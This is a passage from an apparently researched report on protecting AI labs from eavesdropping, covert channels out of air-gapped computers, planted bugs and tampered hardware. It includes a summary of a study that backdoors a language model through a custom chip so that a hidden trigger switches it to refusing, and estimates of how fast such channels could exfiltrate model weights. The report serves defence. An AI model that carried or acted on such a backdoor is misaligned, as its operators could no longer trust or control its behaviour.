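Cipher machines had a similar weakness. According to the NSA's internal history *TEMPEST*, written in 1972 and declassified in 2007, a Bell Telephone researcher was testing an encryption device during the Second World War when he noticed spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. He found that he could use the spikes to read the message the machine was encrypting. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a New York building across the street from an Army cipher centre, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour and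 recovered about 75 percent of the text within another three or four hours.

Bell built a modified machine that kept the signals from escaping, but it overheated and was hard to maintain. The Army rejected it and told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war, people forgot about the problem until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same type of machine about a quarter of a mile down its signal line.

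British intelligence also used such leaks. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987) that during the Suez crisis of 1956 MI5 listened through a telephone in the Egyptian embassy in London while clerks set the wheels of their cipher machine. The clicks gave codebreakers enough of the settings to work out the rest. In 1960, MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ found a faint trace of the unencrypted text on the cable carrying the French embassy's encrypted telex messages.

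Sound leaks less easily than radio waves. The NSA found that even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording, so an eavesdropper normally needed a microphone in the same room (the next section covers planted microphones).

There is less evidence of what other countries got from American machines. In 1962 an officer in Japan found a hidden antenna about a hundred feet from a US cipher centre, under the eaves of a hospital that the Japanese government controlled. The antenna was gone by the next day, and the NSA history does not record what it had picked up, if anything.

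The public learned of the problem in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an ordinary television could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen. With a directional antenna and an amplifier, this worked from several hundred metres away, and from over a kilometre for some screens. Van Eck also demonstrated it on the BBC. He used cathode-ray screens, but digital video cables leak too, and *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024) used deep learning to read HDMI screens from their emissions.

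Kuhn knew of few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything practical from such signals. That is only weak evidence that successful attacks are rare, because a passive receiver leaves no trace on its target and the agencies that use one have good reason to keep it secret.

### How malware makes a computer transmit

Any wire that carries a rapidly changing current acts as a weak antenna. Malware can send data without a radio by controlling what passes over a computer's wires. It alternates between activity that radiates more and activity that radiates less, and a nearby receiver interprets the difference as ones and zeros. The same method works with fan noise, indicator lights or processor heat.

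Much of this research comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) sent 1,000 bits per second by radio from a computer's memory. The fastest channel so far is *TrojPix* (2026), built by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University in China. It changes the picture on a monitor in ways that are too small to see but alter what the video cable radiates. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) also uses the video cable, while *SPECTER* (2026) switches the power to a USB port on and off. The table gives a selection of channels, with most of the older figures taken from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A channel may not reach its top speed and its longest range at the same time.

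| Medium | Channel | Bits per second | Range | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | BitWhisper | 0.002 | 0.4 m | Two infected computers side by side |
| USB power | *SPECTER* | 0.2 to 1 | At the port | A phone or other device plugged in |
| Sound | AcousticMesh | 20 | 19.7 m | Loudspeakers and microphones |
| Magnetic field | ODINI | 40 | 1 m | A magnetic sensor |
| Radio | AirHopper | 480 | 7 m | A phone with an FM receiver |
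| Power line | PowerHammer | 1,000 | 2 m | A sensor on the wiring |
| Radio | RAMBO | 1,000 | A few metres | A radio receiver and simple antenna |
| Light | CTRL-ALT-LED | 3,330 | 9 m | A view of the keyboard's lights |
| Radio | *TEMPEST-LoRa* | 21,600 | 87.5 m | A visible pattern on the screen |
| Radio | BitJabber | 300,000 | 3 m | A radio receiver |
| Radio | TrojPix | 8.1 million | 20 m | A monitor on a digital video cable |

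Removing one component often leaves another that can leak data. Some organisations remove loudspeakers to prevent leaks by sound, but *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) used the electronics of an LCD screen to produce sound that carried data two metres. The receiver can also be an ordinary device already in the room. *BRIGHTNESS* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2020) hid data in slight changes of screen brightness that a security camera could record, and *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver. SCIFs usually ban personal devices, which keeps out phones and watches but leaves the building's own cameras.

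All these channels need malware on the isolated computer first. The malware can use them to send data out, and its operator may also be able to send instructions in by radio. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) showed that some small embedded devices with no radio hardware can pick up radio commands through their own circuitry, but only if the attacker's code is already running on them.

### No confirmed use in a real attack

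None of the 17 espionage frameworks ESET surveyed used a covert channel that would have required TEMPEST measures to stop, according to ESET, as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*.

The best-known claim to the contrary came in 2013, when the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported that malware known as BadBIOS had infected his computers and was passing data between disconnected machines as high-pitched sound. The idea was feasible, since AcousticMesh did something similar in a laboratory that year. But other specialists who examined the files Ruiu released found nothing unusual, and nobody has confirmed that BadBIOS existed.

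ESET's survey ended in 2021 and probably missed some malware, so an intelligence agency could have used such a channel without anyone finding out. But a USB drive that carried the malware in can usually carry the data out, and it holds far more than these channels can send. An attacker has a reason to use radio or sound mainly when drives that go in never come back out.

### What could leak at these speeds

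The earlier formula for the length of a theft, size divided by speed, gives these minimum times:

| Speed, in bits per second | 256-bit key | 1-megabyte document | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (*SPECTER* at its fastest) | 4 minutes | 93 days | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 (RAMBO) | A quarter of a second | 2.2 hours | 254 years |
| 21,600 (*TEMPEST-LoRa*) | A hundredth of a second | 6 minutes | 12 years |
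| 8.1 million (TrojPix) | Almost nothing | 1 second | 11 days |

Most of these channels can therefore leak keys, passwords and short design secrets, such as the settings of a training run or a few pages describing a new method. A key is useful to a thief only with the encrypted files, but someone might already have copied those from a stolen disk.

TrojPix weakens the claim, reasonable until 2026, that no such channel could carry a frontier model's weights. Sending a 6-terabyte model at TrojPix's top speed would take 69 days, or just over four days with the sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved.

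Stealing weights with TrojPix would still be difficult in practice. The servers that hold weights seldom have monitors, so the malware would first have to move the weights to someone's workstation. The malware also stops transmitting when the user touches the mouse, which limits it mostly to nights and breaks. Zhang and colleagues measured the top speed with the antenna 20 metres away, which would be well inside the fence at a large site. The widely reported range of 208 metres comes from a separate outdoor test that recovered a single packet of data.

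Walls are less of an obstacle. The receiver still got about 99 percent of the bits right before error correction when the antenna was 10 metres away behind 30 centimetres of concrete. An office next to a public street or a shared corridor would be a much better target than a data hall in the middle of a large site.

### What AI chips give away

An eavesdropper can also try to learn about a model without malware, from the emissions of the chips that run it. The number and type of a model's layers affect how long each operation takes and how much power it draws, which changes the chip's emissions. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack that inferred the number, types and sizes of a network's layers from a distance, and notes that strong signals of this kind can travel several metres. A description of a model's structure is short, so it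 could be worth stealing by itself or to help someone who already has the weights.

Reading the weights is much harder. The most detailed test, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), used two set-ups. In the first, the researchers held a probe directly over the exposed chip of a small Nvidia computer and took recordings while it ran a tiny image-recognition network. They recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer by comparing the recordings with the power use that each possible weight should cause. Most weights took at least 100,000 recordings to recover, although combining several signals reduced this to about 10,000 in one example.

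In their other test, they placed an antenna behind glass, a metre from a gaming graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights. They could easily count the tokens the model produced. To recover weights, they assumed they already knew seven in a group and tried to find the eighth. With two million recordings, they could rank the right value near the top of a list of 5,106 candidates. They estimate that an attacker who didn't know the other seven might have to search up to 2⁴⁴ combinations (about 18 trillion) to find one weight, and a frontier model has trillions of weights. Horvath and colleagues conclude that exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical.

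Stealing only part of a model might be more realistic. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief who knows which public model was used needs to steal only those. The risk is greater for firms that fine-tune other people's models than for a lab that trains its own from scratch.

Both tests used a single chip, whereas a training cluster has thousands running at once. The chips' signals overlap, which should make any one of them harder to pick out. But chips training the same model often do similar work at the same time, so some of their signals might reinforce each other. There seems to be no public test on a full cluster.

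### How the defences work

Distance is the simplest defence. In open air, a radio signal loses three-quarters of its power every time the distance doubles. In the 1950s, US signals intelligence sites had to control the area for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletype machines at once so that their signals masked each other, or get a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200-foot distance was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most sites could manage, though some signals carried half a mile or more.

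Shielding surrounds a machine or a room with metal. Radio waves that hit the metal set up currents in it, which reflect most of the energy and turn some of the rest into heat. The metal has to be continuous, because waves escape through any gap that is long enough. USA-CERL, the US Army's construction research laboratory, tested wall panels made of foil-backed plasterboard with metal mesh or lead foil. The panels provided 60 decibels of shielding, letting through a millionth of the power, but a seam between panels reduced the shielding by up to 10 decibels.

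In open air, 60 decibels of shielding cuts a signal's range by a factor of about 1,000, so TrojPix's range would fall from 208 metres to roughly 20 centimetres. A bad seam would increase that to about 65 centimetres, which is still inside most rooms. Thin metal does little to block slowly changing magnetic fields, so ODINI's signal can escape a shielded room, but it reaches only about a metre.

Power and signal cables need filters where they pass through the shield. Without a filter, a wire picks up signals inside the room and carries them out, as the CIA found in 1951. A filter lets the mains current through and blocks the higher frequencies that carry information.

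Cables that carry unencrypted secrets are kept away from cables that leave the building, because a signal can jump between cables that run side by side. This is one way plain text can end up on an encrypted line, as it did at the French embassy. Optical fibre avoids the problem because it carries light instead of current. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) lists fibre-optic video links among the countermeasures to TrojPix, along with shielding and keeping malware out.

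### Is routine shielding justified?

The US government has repeatedly found that it was spending too much on these defences. GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), an audit for Congress, cited an estimate that the Defense Department alone spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on them. The Air Force thought protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. Military services often bought protection without checking whether they needed it. One contractor had orders to build a shielded enclosure for an estimated $600,000, until an evaluation found that measures costing about $90,000 would be enough. GAO later recorded that the department issued a directive in 1990 that called for evaluations before such purchases.

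In 1994 a government panel, the Joint Security Commission, went further and judged the threat inside the United States to be minimal, because an eavesdropper needs skill, time and a position close to the target, in a country where the police are hostile. *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, a chapter of its report copied by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a renovation whose cost doubled from $1.5 million to $3 million so that two US programmes could not pick up each other's signals. The commission wanted domestic shielding only in response to specific evidence of a threat, with approval from the head of the agency. Some agencies disagreed, arguing that the measures themselves discouraged spies from trying and that better technology would make the leaks easier to exploit.

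The agencies were right about the technology. Software-defined radios, which do in software what once needed specialised equipment, are now cheap, and academics have published many of the methods. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO for a new review, which would be GAO's first since 1986. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published the request with a memorandum from the Congressional Research Service, which found no sign of a uniform policy across the federal government. The Service also saw reasons for less concern, as large data centres already provide some protection by standing apart from other buildings and running many machines at once. In addition, ordinary hacking works so well that few attackers need to use stray signals.

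An air gap is meant to make ordinary hacking fail, so a state that wanted an air-gapped lab's secrets would have more reason to try eavesdropping with an antenna than it would against a company on the internet. But the lab doesn't need to shield everything. By the Army's formula, shielding a data hall of a million square feet adds about $280 million to its cost, much of it to protect weights that are very hard to steal this way. At the same rate, shielding 5,000 square feet of rooms where staff handle keys and sensitive designs would cost about $1.4 million. For the hall, a fence set far from the building, fibre connections and servers without monitors are probably better value, unless tests on a working cluster show that it leaks more than expected.

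## How have secure buildings been bugged?

A hidden microphone or transmitter gives an eavesdropper a much better signal than stray emissions do, but someone first has to get it into the room. Soviet intelligence bugged American diplomats this way for decades. It hid a listening device in a gift to the ambassador in Moscow, put transmitters in the embassy's typewriters, and built so many devices into a new embassy that the United States tore down the top floors. The device in the gift worked for at least six years, and the oldest transmitters in the typewriters worked for nearly eight. In 2026 OpenAI found a recorder behind a television in one of its conference rooms, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers.

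### The carved seal

On August 4, 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. He hung it in his official residence, Spaso House, where it stayed until 1952.

The device inside had no battery and no wires, so it could last almost indefinitely, as Crypto Museum notes. It worked by reflecting a radio signal from outside, which the NSA's *Cold War* (2021) describes:

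1. Soviet operators in a parked van aimed radio waves at the room.
2. Speech moved a thin diaphragm in a hollow cavity inside the carving, which changed how the cavity reflected the waves.
3. A receiver picked up the changes and turned them back into speech.

When the operators switched off the radio waves, the device gave off nothing that a search team could detect.

George Kennan, the ambassador in 1952, described the discovery in his memoirs, quoted in Congressman Henry Hyde's *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990). Spaso House had just been redecorated under Soviet supervision, with no American watching, and the usual detection equipment found nothing. The technicians searched again in case their methods were out of date, and this time they pulled a device not much larger than a pencil out of the seal. They probably succeeded only because the Soviet operators were transmitting at the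 time.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the United States lost. *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki, 2012), counts six years of eavesdropping on the ambassador's conversations. When the US ambassador to the United Nations displayed the seal to the Security Council in 1960, he said Americans had recovered more than 100 similar devices from their missions and homes in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The State Department's security office had one technical engineer in 1948 and 15 by 1961, according to *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, a history of the department's security service.

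### Typewriters that transmitted

In 1984, an NSA operation called Project GUNMAN found transmitters in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad.

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Small metal arms control the ball, moving in a different combination for each character. Soviet technicians replaced six of the arms with ones that had a magnet in the tip. Sensors inside a metal bar picked up the magnets' movements, and a circuit reduced each keystroke to a four-bit code. After eight characters, a transmitter sent the codes to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst.

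Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the alphabet has letters, so some characters must have shared a code. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball does not move for them. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets had probably filled the gaps by working out which letters were most likely. At 60 words a minute, a typist produces about five characters, or 20 bits, a second. Many of the covert channels in the previous section are faster, but this rate was enough to copy a secret document before anyone encrypted it.

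#### The equipment swap

In August 1983 the NSA learned that an ally had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The bug was so expensive to develop that the analysts assumed there were others, and they expected the United States to be a higher-priority target than its ally. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace the electronic equipment at the U.S. embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States.

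The NSA's staff had 100 days to replace the embassy's equipment. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often did not match the machines. In spring 1984 the team brought in about ten tons of new equipment and took out about 11 tons of old. They carried most of it by hand, because the Soviets shut off power to the lift after the first day. The ambassador told his staff that the replacement was an upgrade. Only typewriters were in short supply. The embassy needed 250, but the NSA could get only 50, which it used in the most sensitive offices.

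About 25 people then searched the old equipment, comparing X-rays of each item with pictures of normal machines. On July 23 a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside the metal bar. He received a $5,000 reward and said later that he could easily have missed it.

Six of the 44 typewriters sent back contained implants. NSA-trained inspectors then found the other ten bugged machines among those the swap had left in place. The swap had covered only the most sensitive machines, so it missed most of the implants. A State Department security veteran explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets could not control where in the building a typewriter went, so they bugged as many as they could.

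#### Why earlier searches failed

Inspectors had nearly found the implants in 1978. They discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year. He X-rayed only the motor and the parts that start it because he expected any bug to draw mains power, but most of the implants then in place ran on batteries.

The Soviets had also designed the implants to defeat American search equipment, much of which dated from the 1950s. The bursts were too short for older receivers to register, and their frequencies were close to those of Soviet television stations. Operators could switch an implant off remotely while a search team was in the building.

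The Soviets probably installed the implants while their customs officials held the typewriters, and Maneki found no sign that any American had helped. A skilled technician could have installed one in half an hour. The first bugged typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976, but nine of the 13 bugged machines there arrived in 1982 or 1984, so most had been in place for less than two and a half years when the NSA found the first implant.

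The damage is unknown because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the machines or for what. The total cost of the equipment swap is also unpublished. Congress provided $35 million for embassy security in 1986, after several inquiries, but that covered much more than typewriters. The Soviets did not allow their own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters.

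### The new embassy in Moscow

Under a 1972 agreement, the Soviets supplied the materials and built the foundations and frame of a new eight-storey US embassy in Moscow. Americans were to finish the inside of the top four floors, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The State Department had accepted Soviet labour partly because it might be cheaper. The department also worried that if Americans built in Moscow, the Soviets would demand to use their own workers in Washington.

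Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee and a harsh critic of the State Department, said the Americans could see little of the work because the Soviets cast concrete beams and columns away from the site. The contract allowed the department only nine supervisors, he said, and at times only five were present.

In 1980, six months after work began on the foundations, the KGB defector Victor Sheymov warned American officials that the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel beams, where nobody could remove them all. He also described plans to dig a tunnel to the foundations and to hide more devices in furniture and equipment. Officials received independent confirmation in 1982, but construction continued until August 1985, when test results led them to stop it.

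Some people blamed the delay on the State Department, which did not want a diplomatic row. Others blamed the intelligence agencies, which were sure they could find and disable every device. Hyde thought both were probably at fault. In 1987 an investigation led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, reported that the United States did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it.

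In fiscal year 1991, the government asked Congress for $270 million to demolish and rebuild the embassy. Congress instead appropriated $240 million over fiscal years 1992 and 1993, and did not approve a plan for spending it until October 1994. Builders tore the structure down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The architect and the builders were American firms with Top Secret clearances, and a new agreement with Russia let them use American materials.

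The building was ready for occupation in May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped. The $240 million is an appropriation, so the final cost may have been different, and it does not include what the United States had already spent on the first structure. The money paid for a design that kept the lower part of the old building, which presumably still had bugs in it, and put the area for secret work above the fifth floor.

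### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder in a conference room for executives. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and connected it to a USB port behind the television. The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the discovery, reported it to the FBI and fired an engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Federal agents arrested him on October 9 on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

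Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. The recorder, whose contents were encrypted, had been in a conference room since about September 28. The engineer had earlier used a workplace software tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. He had no authority to use the conference room. It had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but other cameras had filmed him nearby about six times in September. On October 5 he entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

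Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought tickets to Saudi Arabia for his wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

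No court has ruled on these allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that he was free on a $1 million bond at the start of December, and that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on December 3 to return him to custody.

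It is also unclear what the recorder captured and whether any recording left the building. The criminal complaint does not say what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, but this was an early assessment and the FBI was still investigating.

In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) listed the bug among several recent cases in its coverage of a Financial Times article about state espionage against technology companies. According to the Financial Times article, OpenAI keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta employees outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter the building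 that houses it.

### Which present rules answer which case

In the Moscow cases, Soviet agents handled the gift, the typewriters or the concrete before the Americans did. Later searches worked poorly because inspectors did not know what kind of device to look for. Tips from outside led to the typewriter swap and gave the first warning about the new embassy. The public record may make searches look more effective than they are, since it contains only devices that somebody found.

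Present rules therefore put much of the effort into keeping devices out:

| Case | How the device got in | Present measure | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | As a gift | Radio shielding, where the government specialist requires it | A recorder that stores sound until someone collects it |
| Typewriters | Probably at Soviet customs | Inspection and secure packaging before shipment | Tampering before the inspection |
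| New embassy | In Soviet-made parts | US citizens as builders, with security staff on site | A builder who works for a foreign state |
| OpenAI | Allegedly with an employee | Vetting, access limits and a ban on personal devices | A vetted employee whom nobody searches |

Shielding would have been especially effective against the seal, because the radio waves had to pass through the walls twice. The 60-decibel panels that USA-CERL tested would have reduced the waves' power by a factor of a million in each direction. The State Department adopted the typewriter measure in 1988, when it built a facility to inspect and package office equipment that handles unencrypted text before sending it abroad.

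In the Army's example, watching the builders costs $1.7 million, less than 1% of the $240 million appropriated to rebuild part of one embassy.

An AI lab in the United States would face an easier problem than the diplomats did in Moscow, where a hostile government supplied the builders, ran customs and could cut the power. The lab would choose its own contractors, even if it couldn't vet every worker on a large site. A lab that builds abroad should take the Moscow cases more seriously, especially if the host government has a say in who does the work.

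These devices captured speech and typing, which do not contain model weights but could reveal passwords, research plans and the training methods that staff discuss in meetings. As with shielding, protecting a few meeting rooms and offices from bugs matters more than protecting the data hall. The OpenAI recorder was apparently in place for only about two days, and finding it did not require a SCIF. But if the prosecutors are right, the person who planted it already had a company badge, so stronger walls would not have kept him out.

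## How does tampered hardware get into an isolated network?

The owner's staff install it, because an air gap cuts network connections but doesn't keep out a server that someone altered at the factory or in a warehouse. Staff then trust the server with the data they bought it to process. Intelligence agencies have reached their targets this way by intercepting parcels and, in one case, by secretly buying the manufacturer. An implant on an isolated network can't send data to its operator over the internet, but it can still do harm. A lab that buys 100,000 AI chips is unlikely to find ten altered ones by testing a small sample.

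### Where someone can tamper

| Stage | What an attacker can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuits or cipher in every unit sold | Crypto AG |
| Manufacture | Parts added or replaced on the production line | The pagers in Lebanon |
| Shipping | Single units addressed to a known buyer | The NSA's interceptions |
| Repair | Replacement parts, or a machine that comes back from the workshop | No well-documented public case |

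An attacker who changes a hardware design reaches every customer, but any of them may discover the change. Tampering with a parcel in transit lets the attacker choose the victim and alter only a few units.

Data that an implant has stored may also leave an isolated lab when it returns a broken server to the maker for repair, so the lab would do better to destroy failed parts on site.

### Parcels opened on the way

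Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to a buyer to tamper with it. The best evidence for it is a 2010 article in an internal NSA newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. The article describes how NSA staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on. One beacon contacted the NSA several months later, and the agency used it to explore the network. The article describes such operations as among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit.

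The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*, with a photograph of staff opening a Cisco box (Engadget, *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers*, 2014). The document doesn't identify the targets or the number of devices. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that it also doesn't identify any particular Cisco product or implant technique. The beacon that made contact must have had some route to the outside. The case therefore shows that altered equipment can reach well-defended networks, but not that an implant can send data out of an air-gapped one.

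According to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), US authorities hid location trackers in selected AI chip shipments that they suspected were heading to China in breach of export controls. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but two people in the trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had trackers inside the servers as well. All the sources were anonymous. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products.

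A tracker reports a server's location and does not touch its data, but anyone with enough access to hide one inside a server could hide something worse. Resellers found and removed some of the trackers, so a buyer who opens the machines has at least a chance of finding hidden hardware.

### A manufacturer owned by spies

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its products. According to Crypto Museum, each agency held half the shares from June 1970, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

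The machines' output looked random, but the encryption was weak enough for the agencies to break, as Gizmodo explains. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The evidence is unusually good because Miller drew on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German oral history, and officials in neither country disputed the documents' authenticity.

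The weakness was part of the design of Crypto AG's machines, so customers could not have found it by comparing one machine with another. To protect themselves, they would have needed to analyse the cipher or distrust the seller. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded. The explosions and an attack on walkie-talkies the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Western security sources told Reuters that Israel's Mossad had led the operation (*How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*).

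The pagers had no network to infiltrate, but they are the best public test of how well a suspicious buyer's inspections work. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing, because the makers had designed the battery to hide its explosive from X-rays. Schneier writes in *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* that Israeli officials believe Hezbollah also took some of them apart.

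Checks on the supplier failed too. The sellers had licensed the name of a real Taiwanese brand and created web shops and forum posts for a battery that was not on the market. Since nobody else made that model, Hezbollah had no genuine battery to compare with the ones it bought. The NSA's technicians, by contrast, found the typewriter implants by comparing X-rays of the typewriters with those of normal machines.

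The one clue, which Hezbollah noticed, was that the battery drained too fast. The explosive took up about a third of the battery pack, so the pack held less energy than its weight implied. Measuring the battery's performance against its specification might therefore have revealed more than the scanner did, if someone had followed up the result.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips in equipment from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, that was used by about 30 companies and several US government agencies. The report cited 17 unnamed sources, according to Reuters' *Apple, Amazon deny Bloomberg report on Chinese hardware attack* (2018).

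Apple and Amazon, two of the alleged victims, denied the story, and Apple demanded a retraction. Supermicro said it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had reported one. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies (Fleishman, 2018), and Britain's NCSC took the same position. Supermicro (2018) said that in December an outside firm tested a sample of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found nothing malicious.

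Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. As quoted in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021), the new version cited 14 former officials, five of whom said the FBI began an investigation around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Supermicro (2021) rejected this account too, and pointed out that the NSA stood by its earlier comments and could not confirm the new claims.

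Nobody has publicly produced an altered motherboard, and an investigation into workers is not evidence that one exists. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) argued that a photograph would have appeared by then if spies had planted chips on a large scale, and that spies had easier ways to add a backdoor. Bloomberg's story remains unproven, though the method it describes is feasible.

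### What an implant can do without a way out

Like Stuxnet, an altered chip could sabotage a system without an outgoing connection, by introducing errors into a training run or failing on a chosen date. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a paper on attacks that combine a changed chip with a changed model, notes that the altered circuit can stay dormant through all testing and activate after months of use.

An implant can also weaken encryption, as Crypto AG's machines did. Suppose a tampered device produces keys that look like random 256-bit numbers but come from a list of only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who knows the list could try every key in about 18 minutes at a billion keys a second. They would still need the encrypted data, from a tapped line or a stolen disk. The draft SL5 standard relies on encrypted links and disks, so it depends heavily on untampered encryption hardware.

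The third possibility is short-range radio. An implant can contain a transmitter, as those in the Moscow typewriters did, but it still needs a receiver nearby. Thiergart and colleagues call for the machines in a weight enclave to be kept in shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels. In open air, that would cut a transmitter's range from one kilometre to one centimetre, provided the rack doors are shut and no cable carries the signal out.

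### Tampering with AI hardware

The most relevant experiment is in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), which considers a dishonest supplier who adapts a customer's language model to run on a custom chip. The supplier makes small changes to the weights and adds a small circuit to the chip. The edited model behaves normally on any other hardware, but on the altered chip the circuit detects a trigger in the model's internal activity and switches on a hidden behaviour, such as refusing to answer.

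Across three models and three tasks, the attack worked up to 99.5 percent of the time when the trigger was in the prompt. In another version, the model produced the trigger in its own output, and the attack succeeded up to 99.9 percent of the time on refusal tasks. That version is more worrying for an isolated network because the attacker does not have to get a prompt inside. Amgain and colleagues tested the model and the chip's design files without detecting the backdoor, but they did not physically measure a finished chip.

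The supplier in this experiment had access to both the weights and the chip design. A supplier hired to build a small custom device could plausibly have both, but a frontier lab that buys standard accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) does not give the chip maker its weights. The risk would be greater if the lab designed a chip with an outside partner that also handled its models.

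Attackers may not need to alter a chip. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company, working with Nvidia, demonstrated in October 2026 that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that compromising any one component could let an attacker change the weights. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but Nvidia has less obvious reason to exaggerate weaknesses in AI servers.

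### How many chips to inspect

If a lab picks units at random and always recognises an altered one, its chance of finding at least one is roughly:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Here *N* is the number of units delivered, *n* the number inspected and *k* the number altered. For a delivery of 100,000 accelerators:

| Inspected | 10 altered | 100 altered | 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
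| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 6,700 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 26,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At an hour per accelerator, 26,000 inspections would keep 13 people busy for a year, and that assumes inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine. If they recognise only half, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of finding any of the ten. An X-ray can show an extra part on a circuit board, but it is unlikely to reveal a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors. Electrical tests may also miss a circuit that does nothing until it is triggered.

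Sampling can therefore help detect mass tampering, but it is poor at finding a few targeted units. Supermicro's test of a sample could easily have missed a handful of altered boards. A lab can instead inspect all of its encryption devices and other equipment at the network boundary, because it owns relatively few of them.

Inspectors can examine a chip's circuit plans before production, but this still depends on labour-intensive simulation and analysis, according to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of how language models could help.

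### Anonymous orders, seals and signatures

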